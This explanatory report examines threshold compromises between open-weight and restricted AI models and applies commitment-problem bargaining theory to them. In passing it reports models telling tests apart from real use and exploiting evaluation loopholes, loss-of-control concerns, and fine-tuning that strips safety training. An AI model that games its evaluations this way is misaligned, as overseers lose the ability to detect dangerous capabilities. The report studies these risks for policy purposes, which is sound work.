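# Deferred conflict in threshold-based compromises on AI openness and control

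## The dispute over open models and the offer to settle it with a threshold

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn a question into an answer. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should keep publishing the weights of their most powerful models. Restriction advocates want developers or the law to limit access to such models, to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Openness advocates want capable models widely available for research, competition and security, and many also fear the power that limited access gives to whoever holds the models.

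A common proposal for settling the dispute is a threshold compromise. Openness is the rule for models below a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold, and restriction is the rule above it. An event or finding, called the trigger, brings the restriction into force. One objection is that this only postpones the dispute until a model reaches the threshold, when more money and danger will be at stake and lobbying will be heavier. The objection has no standard name or founding text. This report uses "deferred conflict" to mean a dispute that an agreement leaves undecided and that returns when somebody has to apply the agreement.

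### Why nobody can take back a release

A developer can give the public anything from a chat window to a model's weights, training data and code. Publishing only the weights falls between these. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models called open source are in this middle category, because their developers withhold the training data and code.

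A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for abuse, block a customer, fix a fault for everybody at once or switch the model off. It can do none of this once it has published the weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it, share it and refuse updates. A developer therefore cannot undo a release, though one that keeps its weights private can still publish them later. Limits on who may download a model also tend to fail. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites LLaMA 1, which Meta released in March 2023 with restrictions on users that proved hard to enforce.

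Open models also follow closed ones quickly. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. He notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the lag holds and a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, people will have well under a year to decide what to do about the open ones.

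### What each camp fears

Both cases became public in July 2026, after reports that US officials might forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejected such a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries about the dangerous ones, which are very hard to guard or monitor and which nobody can withdraw. He expects attackers to have the advantage in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly with common materials, whereas defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

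The point about guardrails has good evidence behind it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. An attacker can even get the model to write those examples. One skilled team can then publish the stripped version for everyone else, and thousands of such versions already sit on Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

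Restriction advocates also fear loss of control, meaning AI systems that act on their own and that nobody can stop. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* links this risk to openness because wider access brings in operators who deliberately give up control of their agents, or who run them without safeguards to make money. The evidence for this link is thinner, and Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. (Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself.) People who fear loss of control also don't always favor restricting open models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants all frontier development stopped but sees no need to ban open weights to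 achieve that. He argues that open models trail the companies' internal ones and that AI that improves itself would need enormous computing power.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, takes the other side. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla. The letter concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that closed models fail too, since intruders can breach them and outsiders cannot see their faults. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure for its customers. The letter adds that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to find and repair weaknesses.

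Kapoor and colleagues add a political argument to the commercial one. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for everyone who uses it, while anyone who downloads an open model can make that decision themselves. They also argue that open models help science, because some research on how models work requires the weights, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model after its owner retires it.

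Amodei and the signatories disagree most plainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wants to settle this by testing models before release, which may resolve part of the question. But tests cannot show how much danger is worth accepting to keep power dispersed. A threshold handles this part of the dispute badly, because the models that are most dangerous to publish are likely also the ones that give the most power to whoever keeps them private.

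### Marginal risk as a common measure

Much of the argument is now about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models or older tools such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues developed a method for assessing this risk. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly shown what open models added. Their finding was based on the evidence available in early 2024, when models were far weaker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right test for openness.

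OpenAI applied the test to gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained the model to be dangerous, for instance by having it practise hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level for biological and cyber risk. It might have added slightly to the biological capability already available from other open models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release would do little new harm.

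The weakness is the choice of baseline. Suppose each release adds at most a small danger *d* to what earlier models already made possible. A developer who compares each model with the last one never finds more than *d*, but after *n* releases the total danger may have grown by as much as *n* × *d*. Bengio and colleagues warn of this accumulation. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers' safety policies use inconsistent baselines, some comparing a model with a world without modern AI and others with the riskiest models already available. If the baseline moves with the market, total danger can exceed a limit even though no single release appears to exceed it.

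### The if-then commitment and a compromise from 2023

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works through one example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The capability, or tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Footnotes specify that the person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggest that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. If a model can do this, its developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the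 weights. Karnofsky also sees a case for a blunter promise never to publish the weights of a model with this capability, but he leaves open whether the reduction in risk would justify the lost benefits.

People who expect a dangerous model next year and people who expect it never can both sign, since they need to agree only on what would count as danger. Suppose, for example, that an openness advocate would lose 100 units of value under restriction and puts the chance of a dangerous model at 5 per cent. Her expected loss from the promise is then 5 units. A restriction advocate who values restriction at 100 units and puts the chance at 80 per cent expects to gain 80. Their disagreement about the facts makes the deal attractive, but it also means that if a dangerous model arrives, the openness advocate must give up 100 units after agreeing to an expected loss of only 5.

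Karnofsky (2023) had made the political case a year earlier in *We're Not Ready*. In October 2023 developers were beginning to adopt responsible scaling policies, their own frameworks of if-then commitments. Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause AI development at once, but he saw little hope of a big coalition for a pause. He called the policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who thought the risks were far off, manageable, or less important than staying ahead of other countries. He thought all of them could accept that a pause would be right under certain conditions, and he hoped this consensus would lead to well-designed regulation. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

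That bargain was about pausing development. Karnofsky extended it to publishing weights only in the later paper, and tentatively. He did not treat the terms as final. He thought the valuable step was agreeing that a pause needed preparation at all, and that "revising pause conditions can be done from there." His commenters disputed the conditions themselves. One objected that it was unclear from Anthropic's policy when the company would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. Another replied that the conditions were very clear. A third found only one of them specific and noted that there were no terms for ending a pause.

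### The deferred-conflict argument in five steps

1. The camps agree on a form of words. In July 2026 something of the kind looked within reach. Amodei asked for mandatory tests of all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, and thought the idea close to a consensus. The signatories of the Nvidia letter opposed "premature restrictions" and spoke well of protections tied to demonstrated harms. The premise is false if either camp refuses every threshold, however loosely somebody words it.

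2. The words leave the contested judgement open. How capable is sufficiently capable, and when does a restriction stop being premature? This is the best supported step. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and what they recommend is a "holistic judgment" that weighs a model's abilities and likely users against society's defences. Even Karnofsky's careful tripwire does not fix how much damage counts as catastrophic. The consequence of a failed test is in dispute as well: a writer for Tech Policy Press argued that safety reviews need a ban on the models that fail them, and had to answer the common objection that nobody can enforce one. A text that named the test, the score, the judge and the consequence, and that both camps read the same way, would refute the premise.

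3. The judgement falls due when a model reaches the threshold. While every model is plainly below the line, nobody has to say exactly where the line runs. This would be wrong if the camps settled the hard cases early, for instance by agreeing now on what they would do about a set of imagined test results. It would also be wrong if the decision came in small instalments, as it does when developers measure marginal risk against a moving baseline. Then the day of decision might never come, and the compromise would fail without anyone breaking it.

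4. By then the stakes, the organised interests and the uncertainty have all grown. Each of the three needs its own evidence. The stakes have not grown if new models can do no more harm or good than old ones and no more people depend on them. A steady level of lobbying, or equal growth on both sides, would count against the claim about interests. As for uncertainty, it shrinks if tests improve faster than models do. So far the signs are poor: Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

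5. So the bargain may break when people need it. This follows only if the added pressure outweighs whatever the agreement has built in the meantime. Karnofsky expected it to build a good deal, including practised testers, workable safeguards and a general expectation that a pause might come. Cases in which the parties reached a threshold under heavy pressure and kept to their terms would tell against the conclusion.

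### One worry in two versions

Restriction advocates fear that somebody will move the threshold when a model comes near it. By then the developer will have spent the money, a rival will be close behind, and there will be some reason to think the old threshold too cautious. They can point to Karnofsky's own suggestion that early voluntary commitments could contain an escape clause, for use when a developer outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies may lower their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, so a single defector could bring down standards at many companies. Anthropic has since dropped a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. With open models, one such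 exception is enough to defeat the threshold, because released weights cannot be recalled.

Openness advocates fear that a vague trigger will lead to early restrictions that are never lifted. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to prove with certainty that a model lacks a tripwire capability. If publication must wait for proof of safety, an official who wants to refuse permission can always find grounds. Tse and colleagues, who set out the benefits of openness at length, would still count an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Within two days of Amodei's proposals, Masnick (2026) expressed similar suspicion in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose headline adds that the company just wants to ban everything that makes them good. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*,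 argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

Restriction advocates favor erring on the side of caution because a government can, at least in principle, lift a restriction, while nobody can recall a released model. The possibility of lifting a restriction does little to reassure openness advocates, because the companies and agencies with exclusive access would have the most to lose from giving it up, and the longer the restriction lasted, the better placed they would be to keep it.

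## What threshold compromises decide and what they leave open

A threshold compromise has to settle six questions: what to measure, where the line lies, who decides whether a model has crossed it, who bears the burden of proof, what the consequences are, and how a restriction ends. Settling all six in advance leaves the parties little to argue about when a dangerous model appears, but either camp can reopen the dispute over any question they skip. Since 2024, officials and researchers have made at least five serious attempts to set terms for open models, and most of these attempts skipped the same questions.

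### Five attempts and where they stand

Only the European Union has written its terms into law. Its AI Act obliges the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build products on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the version of 27 July 2026, exempts a developer from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

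The exception does not cover a model "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can qualify for that label by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The rules are in use, and companies that build on a model can report its developer to the Commission through the procedure set out in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

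The United States considered the same problem in July 2024, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden had requested the report by executive order from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act if risks crossed them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). The testing framework that the White House adopted in August 2026 covers only closed models, according to Tech Brew, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished in October.

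The other three are proposals, including Karnofsky's tentative rule against publishing the weights of a model that has his tripwire capability. In 2024 he thought regulators might be able to write rules based on tested practice in about two years, around autumn 2026. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still found no thresholds specific to open-weight models.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want a developer to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks. They expect most models to qualify. Vetted researchers would get access to models above a safety threshold if those models had clear scientific value.

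The leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, for instance against foreign theft of their models. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposed in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that any company claiming this protection should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The protection does not exist yet. In August it was a proposed bill, which Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as a ruse.

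### What to measure and where to draw the line

The European threshold is the firmest of the five. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and the result leaves little room for dispute. But computation is a proxy for ability that goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 3 × 10^25 operations today is well above the threshold. An equally capable model will need 10^25 in a year and about 3 × 10^24 in two, when it will no longer trigger the presumption.

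NTIA had already seen a size threshold fall behind model capabilities. Biden's order of October 2023 covered models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters. By the time the agency reported nine months later, Meta had released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, too few for the order to cover. On a number of benchmarks, it beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was large enough to be covered. Some biological design tools also fell below the threshold, with only a few hundred million parameters.

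The drafters of the AI Act expected its threshold to need updating. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* includes a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law, which calls for officials to adjust the number as algorithms and hardware improve and to supplement it with capability tests. Article 51, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the Commission responsible for amending the thresholds. This keeps the rule useful, but it also gives both camps a reason to keep pressing the Commission about where to set them.

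The idea behind the number also differs from what the two camps are arguing about. A model belongs in the European category because it is among the most advanced, but restriction advocates mainly care whether it can help somebody kill a large number of people. Its rank is not a measure of that danger, since the best model of its day could be harmless, and in a few years a model well behind the leaders could be more dangerous than anything available now.

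Karnofsky described an ideal experiment for measuring the danger itself. People with no relevant expertise would get basic equipment and an AI model and try to make and release a weapon, while a control group would try without the model. This experiment would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can instead have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive, so most evaluators use simpler tests, such as questions about biology.

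These tests are deliberately easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. To deal with this uncertainty, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the safeguards apply once tests suggest that the dangerous ability is fairly near. The developer of a closed model would then pay for better security somewhat early, but the developer of an open model could have to give up publishing it because of an ability it does not have.

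NTIA went furthest in showing what a finished threshold might look like. Its appendix contains a sample grid for the risk that AI helps somebody build a weapon. One axis is the expertise the person would still need, from a doctorate down to that of an average adult. The other is how hard the materials are to obtain, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. Of the 16 combinations, 11 list restricting model weights as a possible response. In nine of those, the agency could choose another measure instead, such as controlling the materials. In the other two, an average adult or a hobbyist could do the work but the materials are already heavily regulated. Restricting models is the only option listed there, though the agency could still decide against it. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and did not recommend these particular cutoffs, but it shows how much an agency can specify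 without deciding when to restrict a model.

Özcan and colleagues would leave the thresholds to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, working with specialists in fields such as biology. Their own example suggests that these specialists may disagree. Reports from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and saw general-purpose models as a possible future concern, while RAND examined the general-purpose models and treated the danger as much more urgent. A committee with members from both might struggle to set a threshold, even though it would easily agree on what AI can do now.

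### Who decides and who has to prove the case

European law sets out a clear procedure for classifying models as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception that presents no such risk, but if the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

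A European developer whose model crosses the computation threshold has to prove the model safe enough to escape the label. NTIA instead wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted weights, and it thought officials should consider intervening only when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to demonstrate safety.

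Suppose evaluators put the chance that an open model would enable a mass attack at between 1 and 20 per cent, and cannot narrow the range. An official following NTIA's standard could reasonably say that the evidence is too weak to justify a restriction. An official following Özcan and colleagues could just as reasonably say that the developer has not shown the model to be safe. Both have the same test results and may even agree about the threshold, but when the evidence is this uncertain, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

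Under the Manhattan Institute's exchange, a company may prefer to fail the evaluation, whereas developers in most threshold schemes want to pass. The institute observes that leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If a failed evaluation excused a company from publishing but left its antitrust protection in place, failing would be better for its business. The evaluators would then have to guard against companies exaggerating the danger of their models. The institute's summary calls for independent evaluations but does not say who would choose the evaluators or what would happen to the antitrust protection after a failure.

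Karnofsky wanted developers to apply their own commitments at first, with outside auditors and eventually regulators taking over some of the judgement. NTIA gave the decision to whichever agency was responsible for the risk in question, but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. NTIA's plan also depended on there being enough time between a capability appearing in a closed model and the same capability appearing in an open one, a period it called the "policymaking runway". For cyber capabilities, officials would have only the four to seven months that Hedlin cites to collect the evidence, judge it and impose a restriction, and any court challenge would use up part of that time.

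### What follows and how it ends

Under Europe's precise procedure, crossing the line has mild consequences. The developer of an open model loses its exemption from the two documentation duties and takes on further ones, such as evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks, but it may still publish the weights. The Commission also has a stronger power. Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to another recital, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, compliance may be harder to secure after an open release. The Commission would therefore need to act before publication, and the Act does not specify what kind of danger would justify stopping a release.

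The three instruments that include keeping weights private as an option differ in how much they would restrict access. NTIA's options range from limits on publishing weights, with public access to a hosted model, to a complete ban on distribution. Karnofsky's candidate rule would forbid publication, though he thought some catastrophic risks might justify tighter protection of closed models but not the loss of an open one. Özcan and colleagues prefer intermediate forms of access. They would let approved researchers download a model, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data, and let others experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment from which they cannot take the weights.

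The compromises include much less detail on how a restriction would end. The Commission can reassess a model it designated itself if the developer asks at least six months later and gives new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again after another six months. Article 52 does not provide the same route for a model that entered the category by crossing the computation threshold. Özcan and colleagues hope that better methods of tracing models might one day allow more capable ones to be released, but accept that some models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Karnofsky's escape clause could end a voluntary commitment because a competitor had made progress, not because the danger had fallen.

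The table compares the answers. "Blank" means the proposal contains no definite answer. The entries for the Manhattan Institute are based on its summary.

| Question | NTIA | EU AI Act | Karnofsky | Özcan and colleagues | Manhattan Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Indicators for each risk, to be chosen later | Training computation, and capability relative to the most advanced models | Ability to help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction | Ability in specific threat scenarios | Risk, by methods left blank |
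| Where is the line? | Blank | 10^25 operations, which the Commission can amend | A "substantial" chance of success, perhaps over 10 per cent | Blank | Blank |
| Who decides? | The agency responsible for the risk | The Commission | Developers, later auditors and regulators | Safety institutes develop the standards; final judge blank | Independent evaluators, not named |
| Who must prove the case? | The government | The developer | The developer, if there is a buffer | The developer | The developer |
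| What follows? | Anything from no action to a ban | More duties; publication still allowed | Possibly a ban on publishing weights | Access for vetted researchers | Release after a pass; blank after a failure |
| How does a restriction end? | Blank | Review after six months, for designated models only | Blank | Better safeguards might allow release; procedure blank | Blank |

Some of these omissions are harmless. If NTIA had not yet chosen a test for hacking ability, specialists could choose one later without either camp giving up anything it cared about. Leaving the thresholds themselves unset is more serious. NTIA wanted officials to take full account of the benefits of openness when they set thresholds, so officials would have to decide how much research, competition and dispersed power are worth against some chance of a mass attack. The two camps already disagreed about that. The standards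 that Özcan and colleagues use, "credible evidence" and "effectively mitigated", require the same judgment. Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would move people on from arguing about whether open models are good or bad, but he could not say whether his own rule should apply to open models without weighing their benefits, which reopens that argument.

The bottom row has the fewest answers, which favours restriction advocates, because none of the five compromises gives openness advocates a complete procedure for lifting a restriction. Only the EU answers nearly every question, and it could do so partly because its answer to "what follows?" burdens openness advocates relatively little.

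### The case for leaving some questions open

Lawyers have a respectable defence of agreements like these. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Judges, for example, can agree that a defendant should win without sharing a theory of justice. Sunstein thought such agreements save time, let the losing side keep its deeper convictions, and leave room for people to change their minds.

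Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They proposed that researchers who focus on AI's present harms and those who focus on its long-term dangers cooperate on policies both groups support, without first settling whose concerns matter more.

The monitoring part of NTIA's plan fits this model very well. Both camps can support monitoring because each expects the results to support its view. It is a specific step that the government can start right away, and neither camp has to concede anything about open models to agree to it.

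Sunstein separated agreement on a particular outcome from agreement on a general formula whose application people still dispute, and he recognised that the second kind is common in constitutions. The restriction half of a threshold compromise, "restrict models that are too dangerous", is such a formula. Both camps can accept it because neither knows yet which models it covers. Sunstein's case for agreeing on particulars therefore supports joint monitoring much better than it supports an undefined threshold.

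Constitutional scholars have also defended vaguer agreements. In *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011), Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg studied constitutions that leave questions for later, often with a clause saying the legislature will regulate a matter "by law". Deferring a question can help drafters agree sooner and avoid locking in a mistake when they know too little. Dixon and Ginsburg also warned that a constitution that defers too much may settle too little to be useful.

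The parties should defer a question if *p* × *D* is less than *C*, where *C* is the loss from settling it now, *p* is the chance that it ever needs an answer, and *D* is the loss from settling it then, after allowing for anything they learn in the meantime. Suppose settling now means a loss of 10 units and settling later a loss of 40. If the question has a 10 per cent chance of arising, deferral has an expected loss of 4, so the parties should defer. At 50 per cent the expected loss is 20, and they should settle now. Deferral therefore works best when the question may never arise, or when time makes it easier to answer, for instance because the parties have come to trust each other.

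The question now seems likely to arise eventually. Özcan and colleagues describe a case from 2025, in which Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated in May of that year, then outscored Opus 4 on a combined set of capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been well below any sensible threshold. But Anthropic had already judged its own model close to a threshold, and anyone could download a rival of broadly similar ability. Developers and governments had no agreed procedure for finding out whether R1 was dangerous too.

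Trust has not had much chance to grow either. The order behind NTIA's report lasted only six months after the report was published. The exchange proposed by the Manhattan Institute could build more trust, because openness advocates could judge a company by its record of releasing models on schedule year after year. But it would have to begin with an antitrust exemption that some critics already regard as a trick. The Chinese companies that publish most of the capable open-weight models have joined none of these bargains. By contrast, the factions that write a constitution usually have to live under it together, which gives them some reason to build trust.

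Threshold compromises differ most from constitutions in what happens while a question stays open. When a constitution's drafters leave a matter to the legislature, the legislature can usually still choose either answer years later. NTIA recognised that restrictions on open models work best before a capability appears in one, because it may be impossible to remove afterwards. If the parties have not agreed by then who bears the burden of proof, a developer can settle the question by publishing first. The parties can leave test design to specialists for a while, but they need to agree beforehand whether a developer may publish while the specialists are still unsure.

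## Why the same bargain can be harder to keep later

Even if the camps settled all six questions in clear terms and signed in good faith, one camp might later have good reason to break the agreement. If it gained political strength before a model reached the threshold, it might expect to win more by reopening the dispute than by keeping its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. They developed most of the theory to explain wars, but it also applies to legislatures.

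### Why anyone fights at all

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever go to war. War is expensive, so two states that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both prefer to agree on something like that result without fighting. He imagined two people dividing $100, either of whom can start a fight. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole sum, so on average it is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gave each of them more than $30.

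Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational leaders go to war. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and determination, and a reason to bluff about it. The second is that the sides cannot trust each other to keep a deal. He also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but thought this rarely explained much, because states can usually add money or some other issue to the bargain.

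Camps within one country have courts and elections, which warring states lack. But a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one promised. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats "the inability of one Congress to bind another" as a possible source of the same difficulty. A fight between the two AI camps would be an open political struggle over a law, with lobbying, lawsuits and campaign money, and either camp could lose everything.

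### A promise of half the prize

Let *V* be the total value in dispute when a model reaches the threshold, and let *x* be the part the agreement promises to restriction advocates. If *V* = 100, then *x* = 100 would give restriction advocates all they want, and *x* = 0 would let developers publish everything. An agreement with *x* = 50 might forbid publication but let vetted researchers download the model. If the camps fight instead, restriction advocates win all of *V* with probability *p*, and fighting reduces the two camps' payoffs by *c_R* and *c_O*, respectively.

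A fight is then worth *pV* − *c_R* to restriction advocates and (1 − *p*)*V* − *c_O* to openness advocates. Under the agreement they get *x* and *V* − *x*. Comparing the two shows that both camps will keep the promise if

*pV* − *c_R* ≤ *x* ≤ *pV* + *c_O*.

The table shows what happens to a promise of 50 when *V* is 100 and a fight costs each camp 5.

| Chance that restriction advocates would win | Value of fighting to restriction advocates | Value of fighting to openness advocates | Terms both prefer to a fight | The promise of 50 |
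|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 | Holds |
| 0.47 | 42 | 48 | 42 to 52 | Holds |
| 0.30 | 25 | 65 | 25 to 35 | Openness advocates gain 15 by breaking it |
| 0.70 | 65 | 25 | 65 to 75 | Restriction advocates gain 15 by breaking it |

At 0.47 the balance of power has moved slightly, but the losses from a fight still protect the agreement. At 0.3 they no longer do, because openness advocates would get 65 by fighting and only 50 by keeping their promise. They will keep it only if breaking it carries a further penalty of at least 15. A rule that takes effect automatically and is hard to repeal could impose that penalty.

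Openness advocates may not need to fight for their gain. At 0.3, both camps would prefer new terms worth 30 over a fight. Restriction advocates would get only 25 by fighting, so they would probably accept the new terms, even if they objected. The agreement might then fail without an open breach, through an amendment that raised the threshold or added an exception.

A bargain can become harder to keep even when both sides make it in good faith. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to guarantee it won't exploit its future strength, and a declining rival that would like to accept the guarantee. Both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Fearon uses Russia before 1914 as an example. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack by Austria-Hungary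 and Germany. Once Russia was stronger, though, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it.

### When restriction advocates gain power

The last row of the table shows the case openness advocates fear. Perhaps somebody has used an open model in an attack, and the public now wants strict controls. Restriction advocates could get 65 by fighting, so they might demand a lower threshold or an end to researchers' access. Openness advocates would then need the same penalty of 15 to protect their half.

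Supporters of openness are in a worse position if conceding the restriction strengthens the other side. States face this problem when they bargain over strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and Fearon thinks a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Exclusive access to the most capable models could likewise strengthen the camp that holds it, since it brings money and influence with governments. If conceding 50 raised the restriction camp's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, that camp could get 55 by fighting and would have grounds to ask for better terms.

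Whether the weaker side fights depends on how quickly the balance of power moves. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the other side a little stronger. As long as the change is smooth, the weaker side keeps conceding and never fights, because each new demand leaves it no worse off than a fight would. War becomes possible when one concession shifts power abruptly, as when an army gains a mountain pass. In Powell's version, if fighting destroyed a tenth of the prize, the jump in power would have to be at least 11 percentage points to make war certain. Small steps may therefore keep the peace, but openness advocates could lose most of what the agreement promised them through a series of amendments that were not individually worth fighting.

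### Fighting before the threshold

A camp that expects to grow weaker may refuse the compromise. Suppose restriction advocates have an even chance of winning today but expect only a 30 per cent chance by the time a model reaches the threshold. Openness advocates will then be able to get 65 by fighting, so the most they can credibly promise restriction advocates is 35. Restriction advocates can get 45 by fighting now, if a victory today would last. They should therefore turn down the compromise, even though both camps would be better off with one that was sure to be kept.

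Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus, which is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could get by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 100 − 45 − 45 = 10. For openness advocates, the value of fighting rises from 45 to 65, a shift of 20, so the bargain fails. If restriction advocates expected their chances to fall only to 0.47, the shift would be 3 and they could safely sign.

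This calculation assumes that openness advocates can offer nothing before the threshold. In Powell's full model, the rising side can also make concessions immediately, which makes a deal easier. Threshold compromises make little use of this option. Openness advocates benefit immediately because developers can keep publishing models below the threshold, while nearly everything promised to restriction advocates comes later and depends on openness advocates keeping their word. An immediate concession to restriction advocates, such as mandatory testing of all large models, would make the deal depend less on that promise.

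An early fight also makes sense only if the winner can lock in the result. Restriction advocates may find this difficult, since opponents who grow stronger can repeal a law. It is easier for openness advocates because, if they expect to lose power, developers on their side can publish capable models before restrictions begin, and no later majority can recall the weights. A compromise announced long in advance could therefore speed up the releases that restriction advocates most want to prevent.

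*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to countries competing to build superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems.

### What higher stakes do

The deferred-conflict argument relies partly on the claim that more will be at stake when a model reaches the threshold, but higher stakes alone do not break a bargain. If *V* rises from 100 to 1,000, *p* is 0.5 and each camp still gives up 5 to fight, both camps would rather accept any terms that give restriction advocates between 495 and 505 than fight, so a promise of 500 still holds.

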